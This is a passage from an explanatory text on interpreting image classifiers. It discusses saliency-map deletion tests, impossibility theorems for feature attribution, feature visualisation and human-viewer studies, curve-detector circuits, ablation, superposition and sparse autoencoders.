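In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen measured how much this choice matters for breast MRI scans. They trained a vision transformer on 792 scans of single breasts to distinguish malignant lesions, benign lesions and no lesion, then tested seven saliency methods on 116 other scans. A vision transformer divides each image into patches and combines information from them using a mechanism called attention.

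They deleted patches in four ways. Two replaced the patches with extreme values, far darker or brighter than anything in the test scans, and a third used that scan's darkest value. The fourth, attention masking, made the network ignore the patches. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for random order and three of the saliency methods, and lower is better. Gradient attention rollout was designed for transformers.

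| Replacement | Random | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Extreme white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement. The evidence for this is slight at the top of the ranking, where Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout are always close and their confidence intervals overlap. The replacement has a much larger effect on the random score. With extreme black patches, deleting anything damaged the prediction so badly that the best map was hardly better than random order. With attention masking, the same maps were much better than random order. A researcher who had used only black patches might have dismissed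 maps that work well by another test.

Poolpol and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM did well partly because it uses the category. Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each output, whereas some attention maps are the same for all outputs. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three categories, its score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random score of 0.512. Comparing a map made for "malignant" with one made for no particular category therefore favors the first.

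The network classified only 57 percent of the test scans correctly, and the results may not carry over to better models or other tasks. The study's cleanest form of deletion is to skip a patch entirely, which a transformer can do. This isn't possible in the running example because an ordinary convolution needs a number at every position.

One remedy is to delete the highlighted pixels from all the training images and train a new network on them. If accuracy falls further than it does after random deletion, the deleted pixels contained useful information. Because the new network was trained on images with blank areas, their unfamiliarity no longer distorts the result. Poolpol and colleagues cite work by Hooker and colleagues in which several methods did little better than random rankings on this test. But the test takes a lot of computation, and it measures what a new network can learn from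 the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used.

### An impossibility theorem

Tests on particular networks leave open whether a better method might settle the matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on a large class of methods, which includes integrated gradients and SHAP. The theorem applies to any method with two properties:

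- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the average output for the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution is the one it would get from its own function alone.

The task is to infer from a feature's attribution how the output would respond to changes in that feature within some range, such as whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score for "cat". Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of interest. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the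 second assumption.

Take any rule that decides between two such behaviours, say "rises" and "falls", by looking only at the attribution. Call "rises" the default answer. The rule's specificity is its chance of being right when the default is true, and its sensitivity is its chance of being right when the alternative is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

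Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

A model with one input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare

- model A: x
- model B: 3x − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5).

A and B both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in both cases. But B climbs to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls, so near the input A is rising while B is falling. The attribution measures only the total change from the baseline, so it doesn't show whether the output is rising or falling near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can construct such pairs for any two behaviours and any attribution value.

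Integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, but satisfying them does not make its attributions informative about local changes. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which trained networks may not represent. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. First, they prove that for simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a normal distribution, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time for certain baselines. Second, they tested trained networks, including CNNs for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained ten networks, picked 20 test images, changed single pixels by up to 10 percent of their range and checked whether the maps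 predicted the effect.

On the image datasets, every method tested performed close to random guessing, including integrated gradients, which passes both of Adebayo's checks. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the picture), but they did no better. On some tabular datasets, such as wine measurements, these three local methods clearly beat guessing.

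The image results are less damaging to saliency maps than they first appear, because the experiments tested single pixels and people mostly read a map for regions, such as the cat or the sofa. A single pixel has very little influence on a classifier, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that rounding could leave the output exactly the same after the smallest changes. The theorem, however, extends to groups of features.

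*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that quite different models can fit the same data equally well. Correlated features are common in image classification because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually strongly correlated.

### What the theorem leaves possible

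The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient does not use a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to determine whether a function is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, which distinguishes them. It is unreliable for larger changes, as with the function that levels off. Strong restrictions on the model also help, and most methods give the right answer for linear models.

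For larger changes, a researcher can run the network many times and look at the results. Suppose the question is whether a feature affects the output at all. Let ε be the smallest effect that matters, δ the range over which the feature varies, and L the steepest slope the function can have. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that tries n random values of the feature. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

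1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.01, 230 runs give a 90 percent chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 percent of real effects in one plausible case. That is feasible for a small CNN, but this approach could not cover every combination of pixels in a photograph.

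Testing a network on edited pictures works best for a specific question. To find out whether the network in the running example relies on the sofa, a researcher could paste the same cat onto a few hundred other backgrounds and record the scores. The researcher might choose to test the sofa because a saliency map highlighted it, and the new scores can then show how much it affects the output.

Even an accurate map shows only where the network detects something in the image, not what it detects there. Ahmed and Syfullah examined five hand signs that their network had misclassified, making one Grad-CAM map for the correct sign and another for the predicted sign. In all five cases, both maps highlighted the same hand. The network relied on the right region but confused one arrangement of fingers with another. The maps for the wrong signs were somewhat broader, but the maps' 14×14 grid was too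 coarse to show the difference between the two signs that the network most often confused.

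## Feature visualisation: what makes a part of the network respond

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, is meant to show what a unit detects, which a saliency map cannot do. It creates a new image that strongly activates the unit, so that a person can guess from the image what the unit responds to. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, credit Erhan and colleagues with proposing the method in 2009.

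### Making an image by gradient ascent

The procedure resembles training, but the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

1. Choose a quantity to maximise, such as the average activation of one channel.
2. Fill an image with random noise and run the network on it.
3. Use backpropagation to find how the activation changes with each pixel.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
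5. Run the network on the new image and repeat, often a thousand times or more.

The update in the fourth step is

new pixel = old pixel + step size × ∂activation/∂pixel.

This is gradient ascent. For the edge filter and a single 3×3 patch, the gradient is the filter itself, so each step darkens the left column, brightens the right column and leaves the middle unchanged. If the program keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, the patch ends up black on the left and white on the right, and the filter returns 3. The middle column still contains the noise it started with, because its weights are zero. Part of a finished visualisation may therefore have no effect on the unit's response.

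In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly maximised whole channels. For an output such as "cat", they got better images by maximising its score than by maximising its probability. One likely reason is that a probability can rise because the other scores fall. If there are only two categories and both score 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the other score to −2 raises the probability of "cat" to 0.98 without making the image more like a cat.

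### What plain optimisation produces

Without further constraints, the method fails on most units. Olah and colleagues describe the result as an image full of noise and meaningless fine patterns that the network still responds to strongly. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them.

Researchers do not fully understand why the patterns form, but pooling seems to contribute. Backpropagation through max pooling sends the gradient only to the largest of the four values, so neighbouring pixels can receive very different updates.

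One remedy is to subtract penalties from the activation. *SALVE* (2025) uses an objective of this form:

objective = activation − λ₁ × sum of squared pixel values − λ₂ × total variation.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, while 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, so the program favours the smoother row if both activate the unit equally.

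The squared penalty also removes irrelevant noise. With λ₁ = 0.5, no other penalty and no limits on the pixel values, the best patch for the edge filter has −1, 0, 1 in every row, just like the filter. The noise in the middle column disappears because it increases the penalty without increasing the filter's response. But penalties can also suppress real features. A clean edge still adds 1 to the total variation, even though an edge may be what the unit detects.

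### Random shifts, waves and learned priors

*Random shifts* remove patterns that activate the unit in only one position. In Zhang's pooling example, a striped row became 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a one-pixel shift it became 1, 1, 1, 1. A filter with weights −1, 1, −1, 1 in the next layer would return 2 before the shift and 0 after it. Shifting the image at random before each step therefore favours patterns that activate the unit in many positions. Before each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again.

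*A frequency-based representation* describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to pixel-sized ripples, and the program adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. The waves are scaled so that fine ones change more slowly. Without this scaling, plain gradient ascent would produce the same sequence of images as adjusting the pixels. Suppose equal changes to a broad wave and a fine wave in the image would raise the response equally. If the fine wave has a tenth of the scale, it grows a hundred times more slowly, because the scale affects both the gradient and the size of the resulting change in the image. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps pointing towards them.

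Zhu and Cangelosi describe a stricter version by Fel and colleagues from 2023. It fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of photographs and optimises only where the peaks fall.

*A learned prior* is a second network, trained on photographs, that generates the image. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts the text prompt of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, until the generated picture activates the chosen unit. Such pictures look realistic, but a viewer may not be able to tell whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the generator. If the generator draws whiskers on nearly every cat, whiskers in the picture are poor evidence that the unit responds to them. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualisation to the inside of image generators.

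With suitable constraints, many images become recognisable. Zhu and Cangelosi visualised three CNNs and a vision transformer, representing the image as waves and transforming it at random. In MobileNet, a small CNN, they saw edges and fine textures in the early layers, honeycombs and spirals in the middle layers, and shapes resembling fur and eyes in the later layers. The image for the "ladybug" output had red and black spots. These descriptions are the researchers' impressions and would need to be tested against the network's responses to photographs.

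### Photographs that activate the unit most

A simpler method is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and display those that activate the unit most. These top-activating images are the kind of input the network was built for, and finding them requires no penalties or priors.

Their weakness is that features in photographs tend to occur together. Dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces, so nine photographs of dogs may not reveal whether a unit responds to the whole face or just an eye. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation can separate the cause of a response from things that merely accompany it, because nothing in the process favours adding a face if an eye is enough to produce the response.

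Photographs show more variety than plain optimisation, which gives one extreme image. A collection of photographs can contain many different pictures that activate a unit, including some that activate it only moderately. To get more variety from optimisation, Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them.

Generating varied images instead of a single one changed the interpretation of one unit. The single image contained eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon similar in colour and texture to dog fur. For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars, so no single description fitted.

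### The dumbbells with arms

The best-known use of feature visualisation to find a flaw is Google's *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), which visualised the outputs of an image classifier while constraining neighbouring pixels to be correlated as they are in photographs. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The engineers suggested that the training photographs might never have included a dumbbell without an arm.

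Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because it revealed how common arms were in the training photographs, which the engineers probably would not have discovered from the network's correct answers. She also questions whether the arms were a mistake, since people make dumbbells to lift them.

However, the program that made the images used the trained network and not the training photographs. The images most directly suggest that arms raise the "dumbbell" score, which is a property of the learned function. The claim about the photographs is a further inference, which Mordvintsev and colleagues introduce with "maybe". Arms could raise the score even if half the training photographs of dumbbells showed them on a rack, as long as arms were rarer in other categories. Counting arms in the photographs would test the claim about the data, while comparing the scores for dumbbells with and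 without arms would test the claim about the function.

Creel's treatment of LIME also suggests that the dumbbell images provide some functional transparency. LIME lists the inputs that most influenced one prediction, such as a patient's symptoms, and she counts that as a form of functional transparency. She describes the images similarly, as helping people understand which features the algorithm uses. The images also provide run transparency if they lead someone to examine the training data.

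### Experiments with human viewers

The dumbbell images were easy to interpret, but a few striking cases cannot show how much people usually learn from such images. Researchers in Tübingen measured this in a series of experiments between 2020 and 2023.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, studied channels in GoogLeNet, a CNN also known as InceptionV1. They showed people two photographs, one that activated a channel strongly and one that activated it weakly, and asked which was which. As a guide, participants saw nine other images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method.

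Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim that synthetic images reveal what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two versions, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. They recruited 323 people online and asked them to choose the version that activated the unit more.

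| Reference images | Correct choice between two photographs | Correct choice between two covered versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

The first column of results comes from only ten participants. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72 percent for synthetic images and 91 percent for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Choosing channels with especially clear visualisations made no significant difference, so the result was not due to an unlucky selection of channels.

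The photographs may have had an advantage because the participants were also judging photographs. Borowski and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the method is meant to explain how units respond to natural images. Their reply is fair for a tool intended to explain a classifier's everyday behaviour.

Synthetic images should help most in the second task, because a person who knows what causes the response should know which part of the photograph to leave uncovered. They did help, but no more than photographs did. People who saw no reference images were right 60 percent of the time, and always choosing the version that left the main object visible gave 63 percent. The squares had a fixed size, though, so they could not isolate small details such as an eye.

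Later networks were no easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about a million. People guided by photographs scored about 80 percent for every network, and slightly lower for the two newest designs than for GoogLeNet. Synthetic images again helped less than photographs, even for a network trained to resist adversarial changes. They did help more for that network than for the ordinary version.

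These scores came from the easiest version of the task, with photographs from the two extremes of a unit's activations. The researchers then tried a slightly harder version on two of the networks. They replaced the photographs that activated a unit most with ones at the 99th percentile, which still activate it more strongly than 99 percent of photographs do. Accuracy fell sharply when people had photographs as a guide, and almost to chance when they had synthetic images. People had learned what produces an extreme response, but this told them little about what produces a very strong one.

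All three studies used the 2017 method or a version of it on single units. Researchers have since visualised other parts of networks and used stronger priors, so the percentages may not apply to current methods. Experiments with people are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, and they released their data so that others could develop automatic measures.

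### What a maximum can establish

The difficulty people had with the 99th percentile reflects a mathematical limit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) consider a viewer with a perfect visualisation, who sees the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations and knows both values. They ask what this viewer can predict about the unit's response to any other image.

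Two units that each look at two pixels illustrate the problem:

- Unit A: 0.9 × left pixel + 0.1 × right pixel
- Unit B: 0.1 × left pixel + 0.9 × right pixel

If pixels range from 0 to 1, both units reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But if only the left pixel is white, A returns 0.9 and B returns 0.1.

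A viewer can always guess that a new image's activation is halfway between the highest and lowest, and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks, no way of using the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee a correct answer about whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the response never falls as pixels get brighter doesn't help. The viewer gets a full guarantee only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input. If the viewer knows that the response changes slowly enough, they can at least tell which extreme is closer.

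Like the theorem about saliency maps, this result concerns the worst case. Visualisations can still carry information about trained networks, and Borowski and colleagues' participants plainly learned something from them. But the image alone cannot show whether a particular unit's behaviour can be guessed from its maximum.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary trained GoogLeNet. For each category, they compared the activations that a synthetic image and photographs of that category produced in each layer. They scored the similarity on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different categories, such as a cat and a pizza. The score was close to 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

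Geirhos and colleagues accept some difference in the early layers, because synthetic images have unusual colours and textures, but argue that the images should match photographs in the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The result suggests that a network can process a synthetic image differently from photographs and still give it a high "cat" score. The check covers one visualisation method and only the output units, so hidden units could behave differently. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can modify a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its outputs on ordinary images.

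### Visualisations as hypotheses

The best defence of feature visualisation is that it gives people hypotheses to test. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the method would never provide a satisfactory understanding by itself. They used the varied images to form a hypothesis about fur, then checked it against photographs. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend visualisation for exploration but not for confirmation.

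A test has to go beyond the most extreme images. Suppose a visualisation of a channel in the running example looks like fur. A researcher could predict that the channel responds more to cats and dogs than to trucks, that it responds to a fur coat, and that covering the furry part of a picture lowers its activation. They could then test all three predictions on pictures with moderate activations as well as high ones. If the channel also responds strongly to gravel, they need to change the hypothesis. With this kind of testing, a poor visualisation wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion.

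Visualisation can also cast doubt on an existing hypothesis. Researchers often look for a concept such as "horse" by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses a layer's activations to separate photographs with horses from those without. If the probe is accurate, they tend to assume they have found the network's representation of horses.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed that this assumption is unsafe. They collected photographs without horses that the probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe to detect those. Across 148 concepts in a ResNet-50, such probes identified the original concept with 74 percent accuracy on average, compared with 81 percent for normal probes and 50 percent for guessing. A probe can therefore do well by relying on things that often accompany a horse, such as a field or a fence. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues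 recommend visualising what a probe responds to, because people who have chosen the concept rarely question the result. A visualisation full of fences would give a researcher good reason to test the probe on horses in other places, though it would not prove that the probe had failed.

### Sampling many images instead of one

Some of these problems arise because the method looks for a single maximum. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose drawing a varied sample of realistic images in which those that activate the unit are more common than usual. The probability of drawing an image x is

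q(x) = p(x) × e^(β × s(x)) / Z,

where p(x) is how common the image is among natural images, s(x) is the activation, β sets how strongly activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 90 percent of photographs give a unit an activation of 0, 9 percent give 1 and 1 percent give 2. If β is about 2.3, each increase of 1 in activation makes an image ten times as likely to appear in the sample. Images with activation 0 then make up 32 percent of the sample, those with activation 1 make up 32 percent, and those with activation 2 make up 36 percent. A viewer sees many strong examples, but also weaker ones for comparison.

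Such a sample can distinguish units that share a maximum. In the two-pixel example, assume that the pixels are always 0 or 1 and that all four combinations are equally common. With the same β, the sample for unit A then has about six times as many images with only the left pixel white as images with only the right pixel white. The ratio is reversed for unit B.

Zhou and colleagues also identify a weakness in top-activating images. Higher activations are rarer, so selecting every photograph above a threshold tends to include many that barely exceed it. A small change in the threshold can then replace much of the selection and suggest a different interpretation. In a test on artificial two-dimensional data, they compared thresholding with their weighting method at the same average activation. When that average was 6, the thresholded sample differed from the original data by 0.42 and the weighted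 sample by 0.31, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

Nobody can list every possible real image with its probability, so the method uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and steers it directly with the activation. *DEXTER* uses text prompts, but Zhou and colleagues avoid them because words cannot capture every visual pattern a unit might detect. They applied the method to features in DINOv3, a large vision model.

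The result still depends on what the generator has learned about natural images, as with any learned prior. If the generator rarely produces fur without an animal, the sample may not reveal that the unit needs only the fur. Zhou and colleagues also measure interpretability by how close the sample is to natural images, and they prove that their weighting does at least as well as a threshold by that measure. The proof does not show whether the weighting helps people more. A researcher could test this by giving the sampled images to participants in Borowski and colleagues' task, preferably with photographs from the 99th percentile.

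## Circuits: recovering the steps of the learned computation

Researchers can know what activates a unit without knowing how the network computes that response. To find out how, they trace the *circuit* behind it by examining the weights that connect the unit to earlier units they have already identified.

### The comparison with a compiled program

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares this work to reverse engineering. A compiler turns source code into a binary, a string of machine instructions without comments or variable names. An engineer who has only the binary can still try to work out what the program does.

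| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Unit, or a combination of units |

A virtual machine is a program that imitates a processor. In this comparison, PyTorch and the GPU are the system that runs the virtual machine, so a bug in PyTorch's compiler is a fault in that system, not in the program that researchers are trying to read.

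The comparison explains why anyone would study a network's weights instead of testing it on more images. The network in the running example has far too many possible inputs to test but only 127,318 weights. Programs also often have too many possible inputs to test, but programmers can understand a program's behaviour on a huge number of them because the code is a short description of all that behaviour.

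The weights in later layers are hard to read until someone has identified the units they connect, just as the instruction y = x + 5 means little to an engineer who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Olah suggests that identifying these variables is arguably the central task.

ReLU gives a network some advantage in representing each feature with its own unit, much as byte-addressed memory encourages programmers to store one thing in each byte. Without ReLU, a network could store the sum of two features in one unit and their difference in another, and the next layer could recover both. But ReLU acts on each unit separately and would replace a negative difference with zero, so the next layer could no longer recover the two features.

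The comparison fails in an important respect, because a trained network never had anything like source code. Someone wrote the source code of an ordinary program, so the engineer knows that a readable version once existed. Olah points out in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that training turns an objective directly into weights. A readable version of a trained network may therefore not exist, so Lillicrap and Kording's objection still applies. Olah responds to the problem of size by saying that people have eventually understood very large binaries, such as operating systems, but people also wrote those systems in parts they could understand.

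An engineer can learn a lot about an ordinary program by seeing which branches it takes for a given input, but a CNN like the running example has no branches to follow.

### Identifying a curve detector

The most detailed attempt to read a circuit in an image classifier concerns InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying its units and weights much as biologists study cells. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) then examined ten units in one early layer that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. The team studied unit 379 especially closely.

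Visualisations of the unit always showed curves, even when the program rewarded variety. Since a maximum reveals little about ordinary responses, the researchers also looked at photographs from the whole range of activations. Clear curves in the preferred orientation gave the strongest activations, and flatter or tilted curves gave weaker ones. Before the ReLU, straight lines gave values near zero, and curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation gave the most negative values.

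To check this impression, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The unit's activation separated the labels cleanly, but strong activations are very rare. The unit does not activate in 89 percent of cases, and most of its other responses are weak and come from images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves.

Whether this counts against the curve hypothesis depends on how much the weak responses matter. Suppose 99 pictures each produce an activation of 1, and one picture of a curve produces 100. The curve is 1 percent of the pictures but accounts for just over half of the total activation. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of unit 379's activation.

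Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remainder to noise and labelling errors, since they found faint curves in many of the other pictures by visualising the earlier units that had contributed to the response. This evidence is weaker than the hand-labelling, because some of those earlier units are themselves curve detectors, so visualisations of them tend to contain curves.

Drawings helped to settle whether the unit detected clocks, which appeared in many of the photographs that activated it most. Plain curves with no clock raised its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changes of colour and brightness made little difference, and sharp angles had less effect than rounded shapes.

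The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations. Knowing that the unit is a curve detector therefore lets us predict the general pattern of its responses, but not its exact activation for a given picture.

As the researchers rotated a picture, one curve unit gradually stopped responding and the next one started. The ten units cover the full circle of orientations, except for some gaps. Other units, which respond to curves in two orientations, partly fill those gaps.

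The same tests work for features that nobody had thought to look for. Olah and colleagues describe units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. The units puzzled them at first, but this contrast often marks the boundary between an object and a blurred background.

### Reading the incoming weights

The curve units get most of their input from line detectors and smaller, less selective curve detectors in the layer before. Each connection between two channels is a 5×5 grid of weights. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights in the grid form a curve when both channels prefer the same orientation, and that the weights along the curve are negative when the channels prefer opposite orientations.

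For example, suppose a simplified arch detector reads two channels from the previous layer, one for small arches (∩) and one for small dips (∪). It has a weight of 1 at five positions along an arch in the first channel's grid, and −1 at the same positions in the second's. If a large arch activates the small-arch channel by 1 at all five positions, the total is 5. If a dip activates the small-dip channel by 1 at three of them, the total is −3, and the ReLU returns zero.

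The larger unit thus checks for a piece of curve at each point where a curve should be. The negative weights also explain why curves facing the wrong way produced the most negative values. Here a reader can interpret the numbers in the weights file as a step in a procedure because Olah and colleagues already knew what the units on both sides of the connection detected. Claude did not know this for the middle layers of Ahmed's networks, so it could not interpret their weights in the same way.

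Olah and colleagues used a shortcut to compute their 5×5 grids. InceptionV1 has an extra convolution between the two layers, which reduces the number of channels. They multiplied its weights into the next convolution's, ignoring the ReLU in between. Such a shortcut can mislead, as with the pair of opposite edge filters that cancel when the ReLU is ignored but not in the network. They mention the omission, and also that many smaller weights have no known role.

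Symmetry makes the circuit much easier to describe. The pattern of weights rotates with a curve unit's preferred orientation, so understanding one unit largely explains the other nine. Many of the units that feed into them are also rotated copies of one another. Rohin Shah, who summarised the research in the Alignment Newsletter, estimates that symmetry simplifies the circuit about 50-fold in total.

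### Writing replacement weights by hand

The curve researchers also tested whether they understood the circuit well enough to build it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes how filters for striped edges feed line detectors, which feed early curve detectors, and how the line and early curve detectors both feed the final units. The researchers then wrote weights for a new network that follows these steps. According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one of them set the values without looking at the original network, and the circuit has around 50,000 weights.

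They drew curves of many sizes and orientations and recorded how the original and handwritten units responded. The responses approximately matched. Neel Nanda reports in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, that inserting the handwritten units into InceptionV1 mostly recovered its original performance.

Writing the circuit by hand is a demanding test because a mistaken account would probably have produced units that don't detect curves. It gives stronger evidence than a plausible description of a visualisation, which may fit a unit without specifying how to construct it. However, Shah notes that the handwritten circuit did not handle changes of colour and texture as the original did. The account therefore leaves out part of what the trained weights do, possibly including the effect of the many small weights that nobody could interpret.

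A successful reconstruction also can't show that the original network uses the same steps, since different steps can produce the same outputs. Here the researchers had read the steps from the trained weights before writing their own weights, so they had evidence for both the steps and their effect.

### Ablation as a test of cause

Ablation means removing part of a network and running it again, usually by setting a unit's activation to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. DeepMind (2018) used this method to measure the importance of units by how much image classification accuracy fell without them.

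A fall in accuracy after a unit is removed shows that the unit matters, but predicting which images the network will misclassify is a better test of what the unit does. Olah and colleagues found a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers of InceptionV1. It has separate units for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other, and later units that respond to both. If this account is right, removing a unit for right-facing heads should mainly affect animals that face right. When researchers removed a unit that detects right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right.

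An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, because another unit may carry the same signal, as in the earlier example of two units that copy one input. The researcher then has to remove both units together.

Setting an activation to zero can also cause trouble. Zero is a natural choice for unit 379, which is inactive most of the time, but in the running example batch normalisation comes after the ReLU. Suppose a channel has a mean of 1, a variance of 4, a scale of 1 and a shift of 2. Ignoring ε, a ReLU output of 0 reaches the next layer as (0 − 1)/2 + 2 = 1.5. For the next layer to receive 0, the ReLU would have to output −3, which is impossible. Setting the normalised channel to zero would therefore feed the next layer a value that no picture can produce, and the scores might change for that reason alone. Using the channel's average instead, here about 2, avoids the impossible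 value.

### Units with several meanings

Unit 379 is unusually easy to describe. Some units are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One example is the unit whose varied visualisations showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues describe it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualisations contain whiskers and shiny bonnets rather than a subtle property that cats and cars share.

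Such units make weights much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them affects 25 combinations. A positive weight might matter because of cats, cars or both. In the analogy with a compiled program, several unrelated variables share one memory location.

One unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars, with positive weights for wheels at the bottom of its input window and for car windows at the top. In the next layer, much of the car signal passes through several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this arrangement, in which a network stores a feature across units that also serve other features, *superposition*. They suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has units.

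For example, two units can carry three features:

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | ReLU(A − B) | ReLU(B − A) | ReLU(A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both units are polysemantic, but the three units in the next layer separate the features. This fails if a picture contains two dogs facing in opposite directions, because A and B are then both 1 and the next layer detects a car. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. It lets a layer with hundreds of units represent far more features than it has units, with only a little interference between most pairs of features.

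### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features as combinations of units, researchers need a way to find the combinations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that they train for this purpose on the activations of one layer. The original network's weights stay fixed. The autoencoder rewrites the list of activations x as a list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x:

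z = ReLU(encoder weights × x + encoder bias)

x̂ = decoder weights × z + decoder bias.

Each feature has its own column of decoder weights, which specifies how strongly that feature activates each of the original units. These columns form the dictionary. There are usually many more features than units. The loss is

loss = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + λ × Σ |zⱼ|.

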